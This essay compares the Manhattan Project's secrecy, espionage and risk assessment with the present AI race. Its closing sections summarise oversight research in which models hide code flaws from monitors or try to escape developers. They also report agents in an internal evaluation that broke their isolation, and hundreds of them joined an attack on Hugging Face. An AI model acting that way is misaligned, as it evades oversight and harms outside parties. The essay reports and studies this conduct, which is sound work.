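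Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. More recent estimates disagree. Stanford's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026, as Business Today (2026) reported. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, concluded that the gap was widening. According to The Decoder, it found the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older, although DeepSeek had said its model was roughly equal to the newer GPT-5.4.

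Bloomberg Intelligence put China's AI gap with the US at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October, the state-owned China Daily put it at about 3 percent (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). In late November, Ahmed warned of a Chinese lag of up to nine months (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026).

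Some of this disagreement comes from measuring the gap in different units. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scores 144.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released two weeks earlier, scores 154.0. DeepSeek was 6 percent behind. But OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, also scored higher than DeepSeek-V3.2, so DeepSeek was more than seven months behind. A percentage depends on where the scale starts, so months are the better measure for a race. On that measure, China is a real and fairly close competitor, unlike Germany after 1942.

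None of this shows that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Chan testified to Congress that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and public services, not to build artificial general intelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see little in China's public conduct to suggest such a race. Public conduct is weak evidence about a secret project, however. Rendall and his colleagues add that much of the lobbying behind the idea of a race comes from the American technology industry, which resembles the Air Force's lobbying over missiles. They also warn that China may start racing if it becomes convinced that the United States already is.

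China's effort is also harder to monitor than a single project would be. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a changing group of dozens of strong companies. Beijing could leave them to compete or later bring several into a state programme, and outsiders could not tell from benchmark scores which it had chosen.

Supporters of a race can still argue, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner did in 2024, that a healthy lead would let the United States use part of it for safety work. At the average gap, that lead would be about seven months. But in late 1944 the United States was more than four years ahead of the next country to test a bomb, and it did not use any of that time to slow down.

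### "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. They take two premises from advocates of racing. First, superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which implies that the system's abilities would grow very fast and that it could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. Second, states understand this and act rationally to protect themselves.

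If both premises hold, a rival has good reason to steal the project's results or attack its data centres before it finishes. A sudden leap in ability would also leave little time to work out how to control the system. And a race to defend democracy might end it, because a system that could overpower foreign armies would let the few people in charge of it overpower their own country.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face what game theorists call a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does, and would race only if it expects the other to. They illustrate it with payoffs, where the first number in each cell is ours and the second the rival's:

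| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| We race | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(The paper prints the 0, 2 and 2, 0 cells the other way round, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did. Its text makes the intention clear.)

If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*q* to us and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better whenever *q* is above 1/9, which is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But the result depends on the payoffs. If racing against a rival that holds back were worth 9 instead of 2, *q* would have to exceed 1/2, and at 10 or more holding back would never be better. Someone who thinks the United States could win safely would choose values that high.

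Rendall and colleagues doubt that the borrowed premises describe real governments. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, although the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. These doubts weaken *The Manhattan Trap* only to a limited extent, because the case for racing also fails without those premises.

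The weakest premise is one that Katzke and Futerman add themselves, that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. They rely on the enormous data centres such a project would need, but admit in a footnote that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make this harder. It is already difficult because frontier developers use the same kinds of chips to train new models and to serve customers, so an inspector could count the chips without learning what the next model was for.

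### Who checks, and who may call a halt

Katzke and Futerman use an example to show how much the decision to build superintelligence depends on knowing the rival. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, with equally bad results. If the United States cares only about its survival, it should build. If its estimate of the Chinese risk falls to 5 percent, it should not.

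Nobody independent of the Manhattan Project was responsible for that estimate. Groves ran the project and also oversaw the search for evidence that might have removed its justification. The president could have ended the work, but no procedure required anyone to ask him whether to stop when the news came from Strasbourg.

The United States can now do part of this checking better. CAISI, which does not sell models, tested DeepSeek's models and rated them less favorably than the company had. But such tests only measure what a released model can do. Intelligence agencies would have to find out whether Beijing has begun a secret project, and their estimates of Soviet missiles in the 1950s were poor.

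Halting AI development is harder. A company can stop its own training run, but its competitors may carry on. A state project could remove the domestic competitors, but it would leave the decision to an organisation with strong reasons to continue. Its founders could reduce that risk by having an outside body assess the rival, and by making the project's funding expire unless Congress renewed it after seeing the assessment. The review's timing would matter as much as its independence. By November 1944 the Manhattan Project had spent most of its money and had a new target, so a review in early 1943 would have had a better chance of stopping it.

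## Secrecy inside the project and what spies took from it

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets several years before the Army joined work on the bomb. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, traces the idea to 1935, when Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists thought a chain reaction unworkable and found secrecy in science entirely alien. The discovery of fission four years later strengthened Szilard's case.

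### Physicists censor themselves, 1939–1940

In January 1939 Szilard wanted to warn the two men most likely to think of a chain reaction in uranium, Enrico Fermi at Columbia University and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. A bad cold delayed him, and by the time he recovered, Fermi had already discussed the idea at a private meeting in Washington. According to Szilard's reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi first responded to the request for secrecy with "Nuts!" Fermi considered a chain reaction a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent, and the physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if we may die of it.

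Fermi gave way in March, and the Columbia group asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers showing that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Joliot-Curie's team then published the same finding. Nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would show whether a chain reaction could sustain itself. Szilard's friends cabled Paris with a plan to keep that number secret. Authors would submit papers as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised their support.

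Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Fermi had written to him in February about the same research without mentioning secrecy. The French might also lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power if others published first. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, which is still enough for a chain reaction.

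Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about the French result, and official research began in both countries. *New report* (MIRI, 2015), which summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that the French paper caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. That may give one paper too much weight. Ord points out that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer, later the director of Los Alamos, all thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another. But the measurement was harder than the idea, and Weart finds that only the teams in Paris and at Columbia were attempting it. If both teams had kept quiet, other governments would probably have started later, though nobody can say by how much.

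Szilard had more success in 1940. That spring Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite would work in a reactor. Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but the head of the department, George Pegram, sided with Szilard. German physicists soon measured the absorption incorrectly and gave up on graphite. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord is less sure, because Soviet physicists published accurate measurements in the *Physical Review* that year and the Germans do not seem to have noticed.

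In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a draft paper predicting that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new element, now called plutonium, that could undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it. Three weeks later two Berkeley scientists, who had not seen the connection with bombs, published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. German physicists worked out the value of plutonium by July anyway, but Soviet physicists learned of it only in 1943, from spies. Holding back Turner's paper therefore probably slowed the Soviet Union, a future ally, more than Germany, the enemy Szilard had in mind. Grace similarly concludes that Szilard's efforts as a whole probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because Germany fell behind for other reasons.

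The neptunium paper drew protests from as far away as Britain and helped settle the argument. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just become chairman of a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee read the papers by post, released the harmless ones and held back the rest. Within a few weeks it controlled everything that American journals published on fission, without any government involvement.

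Breit's scheme offered much the same terms as the one the French had rejected. He told editors he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so authors would not lose credit. But by June 1940 France was collapsing, and Ernest Lawrence wrote to Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Breit also needed the consent of only one country's editors.

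In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein told Grace that civilian government bodies took over the physicists' system, and that by 1943 the Army had turned it into military secrecy. The people who set it up thought it would be temporary, and even military planners expected most of it to end soon after the war. But in 1946 Congress made it permanent under the legal category of restricted data.

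### Compartmentalisation and the uranium at Oak Ridge

Groves relied on compartmentalisation, the rule that workers learn only what their tasks require. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without his permission, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. He also gave most of his orders aloud. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 6*, he explains that anything on paper was "just a security hazard". Written orders would also have been evidence for anyone who later wanted to check his decisions.

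The secrecy extended to most of the government. In 1944 the War Department told seven leaders of Congress about the bomb so they could get its funding through without debate. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war spending, had asked about the Hanford plant in 1943 and dropped the matter when Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked him to. Stimson and Groves briefed him fully on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president. By then Moscow had been receiving reports on the bomb for more than three and a half years.

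Compartmentalisation could also be dangerous. The best-known case comes from Feynman's reminiscences, *Los Alamos From Below*. Staff separating uranium-235 at Oak Ridge kept getting their measurements of its purity wrong, and Emilio Segrè of Los Alamos insisted on going to see why, over the Army's objections. He saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium dissolved in water and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They said they would. Until he asked, it had not occurred to them that the purified material might explode.

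The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and had reasoned that the plant would never hold that much at once. But water slows neutrons, and uranium-235 absorbs slow neutrons far more readily, so a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction in water. Radiation from that reaction could kill everyone nearby, though the reaction would not flatten a city. Feynman puts the amount at less than a tenth of what a bomb needs, then corrects himself to a hundredth. By modern figures, about 0.8 kilograms of uranium-235 can sustain a reaction in water, about a sixtieth of the roughly 50 kilograms needed as a bare metal ball.

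Oppenheimer told Segrè to go through the plant and note where uranium would collect, while two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe limits, one for solutions and the other for dry powder in boxes. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge, a visit that Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster* dates to 1944. He found more danger than Segrè had reported. In one place workers had stacked boxes on both sides of a wall, which neutrons could pass through. The remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to keep the boxes apart.

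The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules unless they understood them. On Oppenheimer's instructions, he added that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told the physics. The colonel agreed. Oak Ridge then set up groups to do their own calculations, and its engineers redesigned the new plant so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up. Y-12's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)* records that by late 1945 the site had a research group studying safe quantities for the gaseous diffusion process.

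Feynman told this story decades later and partly to amuse, so he may have embellished the details. But it shows why the rule failed. Groves's officers were supposed to tell each worker what the job required, but they did not know enough physics to judge what that was. Nobody at Oak Ridge could have asked for the missing fact without knowing that it existed.

Secrecy also slowed the work. Feynman later took over a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos who ran calculations on IBM punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb, they solved nine in three months, invented better methods and worked at night unsupervised. Some of the ninefold increase had other causes, since their previous manager had stopped supervising them and they later learned to run several problems at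 once, but motivation could still have contributed substantially.

Scientists at Los Alamos could discuss their work more freely. Oppenheimer insisted on a weekly colloquium where they could discuss the whole problem, and the Army accepted it in return for a fence and limits on travel. *The Los Alamos Primer* (Serber, 1992) describes how newcomers who had known only their own part of the project learned in the first lecture that they were there to build a bomb. This openness probably made implosion possible in time, because the design needed experts in explosives, mathematics and nuclear physics to work together. It also meant that a spy among the scientists could learn almost everything.

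### What reached Moscow

The Soviet Union had at least three spies at Los Alamos: Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had joined the British programme in 1941; Theodore Hall, a young American physicist; and David Greenglass, a machinist who worked on the explosives for implosion. Soviet intelligence had its first big success earlier, in London, where John Cairncross was private secretary to a minister who saw secret files. The table uses Ord's dates for the Soviet side.

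| Reached Moscow | Source | Information | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | Cairncross | Summary of the British MAUD report | 2 months after the report |
| March 1943 | Possibly Fuchs | A reactor can run on natural uranium | 3 months after the first American reactor started |
| March 1943 | Possibly Fuchs | Reactors make plutonium, which can fuel a bomb | 34 months after Turner's draft |
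| October 1944 or March 1945 | Hall, or an unnamed source | Implosion | 18 or 23 months after Los Alamos first discussed it |
| September 1945 | Greenglass | Details of the explosive lenses and the initiator, which starts the reaction | 2 months after the first test |
| October 1945 | Fuchs | Very detailed account of the implosion bomb | 3 months after the first test |

Ord writes in his list of spies that Hall described implosion in detail in October 1944, but in his table of Soviet gains he writes that Moscow first heard of it in March 1945.

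The spies supplied about 10,000 typewritten pages in all, by one Soviet estimate. Historians often estimate that this saved the Soviet bomb program one to two years. The two-year figure comes from Richard Rhodes, who reasons that without spies the Soviets would have learned about plutonium in August 1945, when the United States published the information, instead of March 1943.

### What outsiders could infer from the secrecy

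The Army released the Smyth Report, an official account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves knew his scientists would soon return to their universities and talk. As von Hippel explains, the report showed them and the press how much they could disclose, and anyone who disclosed more risked prosecution. It covered isotope separation, reactors and plutonium in outline but left out implosion.

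One sentence in the first edition mentioned that some fission products absorb neutrons, an effect called poisoning, and had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. Someone removed the sentence from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September. The Russian translators said they had used the Princeton edition, but their version included the missing sentence word for word. The American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed this in 1948, as Wellerstein recounts on his blog, *Restricted Data*. Ord goes further, saying that the deletion alerted the Soviets to the importance of poisoning.

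It may have, but the translation doesn't prove it. A reader of Wellerstein's blog compared several copies and found the sentence in the 1945 British edition too, so the translators could have taken it from there without noticing that anyone had tried to remove it.

The other clue was that well-known physicists and chemists had stopped publishing. Ord writes that this led the Soviets to realise in 1940 that the Americans must be working on a bomb. The most famous example is from 1942, when the physicist Georgy Flerov looked for reactions to his own work on fission, found that the Americans had stopped publishing on the subject, and wrote to Stalin. Breit's committee had kept the results secret, but the lack of papers revealed that the Americans had results to protect.

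Groves faced the same difficulty with the newspapers. In a passage of his memoirs quoted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*, he recalls asking editors to avoid terms such as "atomic energy". His staff added decoys such as "yttrium" to hide the list's purpose, but the press could infer from any list that the government was interested. Groves agreed to the list reluctantly and later called it absolutely essential. He could ask editors to keep quiet about what they had guessed, but he could not ask that of a physicist reading journals in Russia.

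### Ord's leak rate and the Soviet factories

Ord infers from this record that even if a group had security as tight as Los Alamos's, its key ideas would leak roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. He therefore argues that AI safety research has to proceed alongside the work of building more powerful systems. Some people have suggested leaving it until just before those systems reach general intelligence, but there will be no time for it then if rivals are only just behind.

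Most of the delays in the table fit his range, though the plutonium idea took longer. The bigger weakness is that every row describes something that leaked to the one country that was good at spying. Germany and Japan seem to have learned little. Ord concedes that the Soviets had unusual advantages. They already had spy networks abroad, and many educated people in the West admired communism. The Soviet Union was also an ally, and Washington was openly sending it industrial information. Soviet recruiters seldom offered scientists money, and found that appeals to the good of the world worked better. Ord suggests that a belief in open technology could move people in a similar way today.

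A more serious objection is that knowing how to build a bomb did not give the Soviets one. When they learned about plutonium in 1943, their programme had about 20 scientists and a couple of tonnes of uranium, but a graphite reactor needs about 50 tonnes. Igor Kurchatov, who led the programme, said that uranium captured in Germany brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year, which equals the lower estimate of the time saved by all their spying. Fuchs's detailed account of the bomb reached Moscow in October 1945, but the Soviets did not test one until August 1949 because they first had to build the industry to make the plutonium.

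Vannevar Bush had made this point to Truman in September 1945, in a letter that Wellerstein quotes to Grace. Bush wrote that the secret lay "principally in the details of construction of the bombs themselves" and in manufacturing. Most American experts took too much comfort from that secret. According to Houghton, they thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, and they were wrong by almost four years. If spying saved the Soviets one or two years, it explains at most about half of that error. The rest came from underestimating what Soviet industry could do.

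The American lead therefore lasted four years even though the main ideas leaked within about three. Ord's conclusion that rivals would be "only just behind" follows only if they already have the necessary facilities or can build them quickly. The Soviet Union did not meet that condition in 1945, but several companies competing to build AI do, so his argument is stronger for AI than for the bomb, the case he drew it from.

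### Stolen weights, copied answers and the present lead

A thief who copies a model's weights gets more than Fuchs could pass on, because the weights are the finished product. Fuchs's notes described a bomb, but building it still required a plant like Hanford to produce the plutonium. The thief needs only enough chips to run the model, far fewer than it took to train. In 2024 researchers at RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and judged that keeping out the most capable states would take much more investment.

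Some losses from AI companies are already public. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and somebody posted them online about a week later. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. The Ding case is closer to wartime espionage because the files described the infrastructure used to build AI models rather than the models themselves.

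Rivals can also learn from a model without breaking in. They can use distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities but not its weights, so the copy is usually worse. Still, a company that sells access to its models cannot prevent distillation entirely. Groves did not face this problem because the Manhattan Project had no customers.

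The seven-month average lag that Epoch AI found for Chinese models, many of which have weights that anyone can download, falls within Ord's range. But it doesn't measure leaks, because rivals also catch up by reading published research, hiring experienced staff and making discoveries themselves. How they catch up hardly matters for Ord's practical conclusion, because a developer that left safety research until it was ahead would have had only those few months to do it.

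Better security could lengthen that time. Protecting model weights need not slow research much, because few people have to copy them. Restricting the flow of ideas does more harm, because if a developer tells its staff only what their own tasks require, the people responsible for safety may not know which questions to ask, as happened at Oak Ridge.

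## How a secret project judged the risk of catastrophe

In the summer of 1942, before Groves took command, Oppenheimer brought a few theorists together at Berkeley to work out how a bomb would behave. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Robert Serber among them. They soon moved on to a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission explosion would make light nuclei fuse and release far more energy. Teller then asked whether the same heat might start fusion in the air.

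Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints Bethe's account of what followed, from a 1991 interview. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can turn into other elements and give off energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to repeat the process, the fire would spread around the world. Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton about the danger. Compton directed the project's Chicago laboratory and was on holiday there. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the trip to July 1943, but Bethe and Ord put the episode in 1942. Compton later said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending human life.

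Meanwhile Bethe checked the idea and found ignition "incredibly unlikely". Nuclei repel each other because they are positively charged, and nitrogen nuclei, with seven protons each, repel strongly. The danger had looked real only because Teller's assumptions were so pessimistic. Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he got back. Teller later had Konopinski do a fuller calculation at Los Alamos.

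### What LA-602 calculated

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report, LA-602, in August 1946, thirteen months after the first test. They compared how fast fusion heats the air with how fast the fast-moving electrons in the hot air radiate energy away. Most of that radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than radiation cools it.

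Where they were unsure of a number, they chose the more dangerous value. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch, that each reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), and that all this energy stays where it is produced. Even with these assumptions, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. Losses came closest to gains just above 10 MeV, or about 116 billion degrees, where they were only about 1.6 times as large.

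No bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. By the report's figures, a bomb would have had to fission about 1,500 tonnes of material completely, and the one in the first test contained about six kilograms of plutonium. According to the abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, electrons in such a large fireball would also lose energy by colliding with light, a process called Compton scattering after Arthur Compton.

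The report ends less confidently than it begins. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) points out that the report allowed for a remote chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way. The report called for more work because its argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory ruled out ignition more firmly. They calculated that the oceans would burn only if they contained twenty times their actual amount of deuterium (heavy hydrogen), and even then only with a bomb of 20 million megatons.

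Bethe was right, but his case was weaker at the time of the first test than it later became. Teller admitted this to Fermi in October 1945, writing that the earlier conclusions had rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts".

### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday magazine. By her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, but the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1942, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

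Bethe rejected the story. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in the 1970s. Just after the war, he had more cautiously told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported. Kent agrees that nothing in LA-602 could produce a figure like Buck's. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

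But Compton lived until 1962 and, as far as Kent knows, never corrected Buck, so Kent infers that Compton did say it. Nautilus is more doubtful, because many of Buck's quotations closely match Compton's 1956 memoir. The most likely explanation is that Compton had a threshold in mind and that nobody calculated a probability to compare with it. Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations.

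Bethe's objection is sound physics, but someone who has to rely on a physicist's answer also needs to know how likely the physicist is to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this in a formula. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

A safety report gives only the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

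The same formula applies to the 1942 calculation. Suppose Bethe's argument ruled out ignition if it was sound, but had a 1 percent chance of containing a serious flaw. The risk would then have met Compton's threshold only if the chance of such a flaw leading to catastrophe was less than three in 10,000. It may well have been that low, since most errors in the calculation would not have meant that the air could ignite, but there is no sign that anyone considered the question.

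### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Ord, its designers expected a yield of about 5 megatons, though other accounts give up to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the test remains the largest American nuclear explosion.

About 40 percent of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, which the designers expected to take part in the reaction. The rest was lithium-7, which they treated as inert. The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People* explains that fast neutrons turned the lithium-7 into helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very energetically. The lithium-7 ended up contributing more energy than the lithium-6.

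*The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how the Castle Bravo explosion trapped scientists in their bunkers and caught ships outside the calculated danger zone. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that the fallout exposed about 665 islanders to too much radiation and forced the evacuation of three atolls. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

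Ord concludes that we should not be too sure the scientists of 1942 had managed the risk of ignition. By 1954 the weapons laboratory knew more about fusion and had spent much longer on the calculation, but it still left out an important reaction. LA-602 could likewise have overlooked some other way for air to burn.

The comparison with Bravo is limited because the two calculations had different aims. Bravo's designers were trying to predict the yield, so they could err in either direction. Konopinski and his colleagues were trying to show that ignition could not happen even on assumptions far more pessimistic than they believed realistic. A threefold error would have eliminated their smallest margin, but that margin applied to a temperature no bomb could produce in a large enough volume of air. Bravo is better evidence that experts can miss a whole reaction than that the atmosphere was ever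 in danger.

### Two deaths at Los Alamos

Los Alamos handled more ordinary dangers less carefully. On 21 August 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was working there alone at night, stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the core and brought it close to a chain reaction. When he dropped one onto the pile, it went critical. He died of radiation sickness 25 days later.

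Los Alamos then required a second person and extra alarms for such experiments. On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment to colleagues, with the same core. He was lowering a beryllium shell over the core, using a screwdriver blade to keep the shell from closing. The screwdriver slipped, and Slotin died nine days later. The laboratory stopped doing this work by hand only after the accident, and moved the operators to a control room about 400 metres away.

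The physicists understood this danger, so better calculations would not have saved either man. The physicists needed someone with the authority to forbid the method, because the experimenters had grown used to it and, after the first death, their laboratory chose a remedy that let it continue.

### Who could have checked the answer

The scientists took Teller's worry seriously, and Ord credits them for it. But everyone who worked on the answer belonged to the project and wanted it to succeed. Compartmentalisation kept the calculations from most other physicists and left some senior people unsure. James Conant, one of the leaders of American wartime science, watched the first test and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

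Secrecy kept outsiders from questioning the risk before the first test, but one did so once the bomb was public. In March 1946, before a planned underwater test, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe to ask whether a bomb might ignite the sea. Bridgman admitted to knowing little nuclear physics, but thought the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. His letter reached Groves.

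Outside criticism can correct a risk assessment, as it did in a later dispute over a particle collider. When Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to open the collider around 2000, some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would consume the earth. Physicists reviewed the danger for the laboratory and published their work. On one set of assumptions, they could show only that the risk was below about one in 10,000, which they said left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew that judgement after Kent criticised it. But publication doesn't guarantee a quick correction. The collider had been running for five years before two other researchers found and fixed a separate gap in the safety argument.

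A secret project can have outsiders check its calculations even if it cannot publish them. Ord suggests a second team that works on the problem separately, and a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead. In 1943 such a team could have come from the physicists developing radar, many of whom already did secret work and had no stake in the bomb. Kent would also require that the reviewers have nothing to gain from the experiment and that somebody set the acceptable risk before anyone calculates the actual risk. If the limit is set afterwards, the people who want to go ahead can decide that whatever number they got is low enough.

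The reviewers would also need to see the whole calculation and report to someone other than the project's director. In wartime that probably meant the president, who could have delayed the test. Every additional physicist who knew about the bomb would have increased the risk of a leak, but reviewing this one question would have required perhaps half a dozen people.

Even this would not answer Ord's further objection that a handful of scientists from one country should not decide such a question for everyone. Stopping the American project would not have removed the danger, because if Teller had been right, a German bomb could also have ignited the atmosphere.

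### The "Compton constant"

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) applies Compton's idea to AI, defining the "Compton constant" as the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-author, has urged AI companies to calculate it. The paper gives Compton's figure as three in 100,000, ten times what Buck reported, and calls the story apocryphal.

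They have weaker models supervise stronger ones in four games. In one, the stronger model hides a flaw in a computer program and the weaker one tries to spot it. In another, a simulated AI tries to escape from its developer while a monitor tries to stop it. They rate the players with Elo scores, which come from chess, and estimate how often supervision would succeed if the stronger model were 400 points ahead in general ability. In chess, that lead would win it about ten games in eleven. The estimates were 9.4 percent for the escape game, 10.0 percent for the hidden flaw, 13.5 percent for a game of social deception and 51.7 percent for judging a debate, where guessing would score 50 percent.

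They also show how risk builds up if developers have to repeat the process. If each attempt fails with probability *p* and attempts come at intervals of τ, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − *p*). With a 10 percent risk once a year, that takes about six and a half years.

The main objection is that AI has no counterpart to the physics in LA-602. Konopinski and his colleagues did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, but they could set an upper limit, because two nuclei cannot react without meeting. No known law sets a comparable limit on what an AI system might do. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simplified and that they told the models to be deceptive. The games' resemblance to what companies do is also unclear, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case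 of a frontier developer using such supervision methods in production.

Without a shared theory, estimates of the risk from AI vary enormously. Engels and colleagues report that Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist, considers the risk negligible, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts it at 10 to 20 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that some researchers' estimates are far higher. Amodei's range is more than 30,000 times Compton's threshold, although it covers the whole development of the technology rather than a single test. At that level the formula from *Probing the Improbable* hardly matters, because a hidden flaw in the reasoning can add little to a risk that is already 10 percent. Compton's colleagues had a good argument that the danger was nil, but nobody has such an argument for superintelligent AI.

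A company could still adopt the other half of Compton's approach by stating in advance what level of risk would make it stop. It could also learn from smaller failures. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg suggest testing a theory of rare disasters by checking whether it correctly predicts smaller, more common ones.

### Harm during internal testing

One such failure came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because the attack happened during an internal evaluation, a safety review held only before a model's release would have come too late. Similarly, a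 review of the atomic bomb before Hiroshima would have come after the test that might have ignited the atmosphere.

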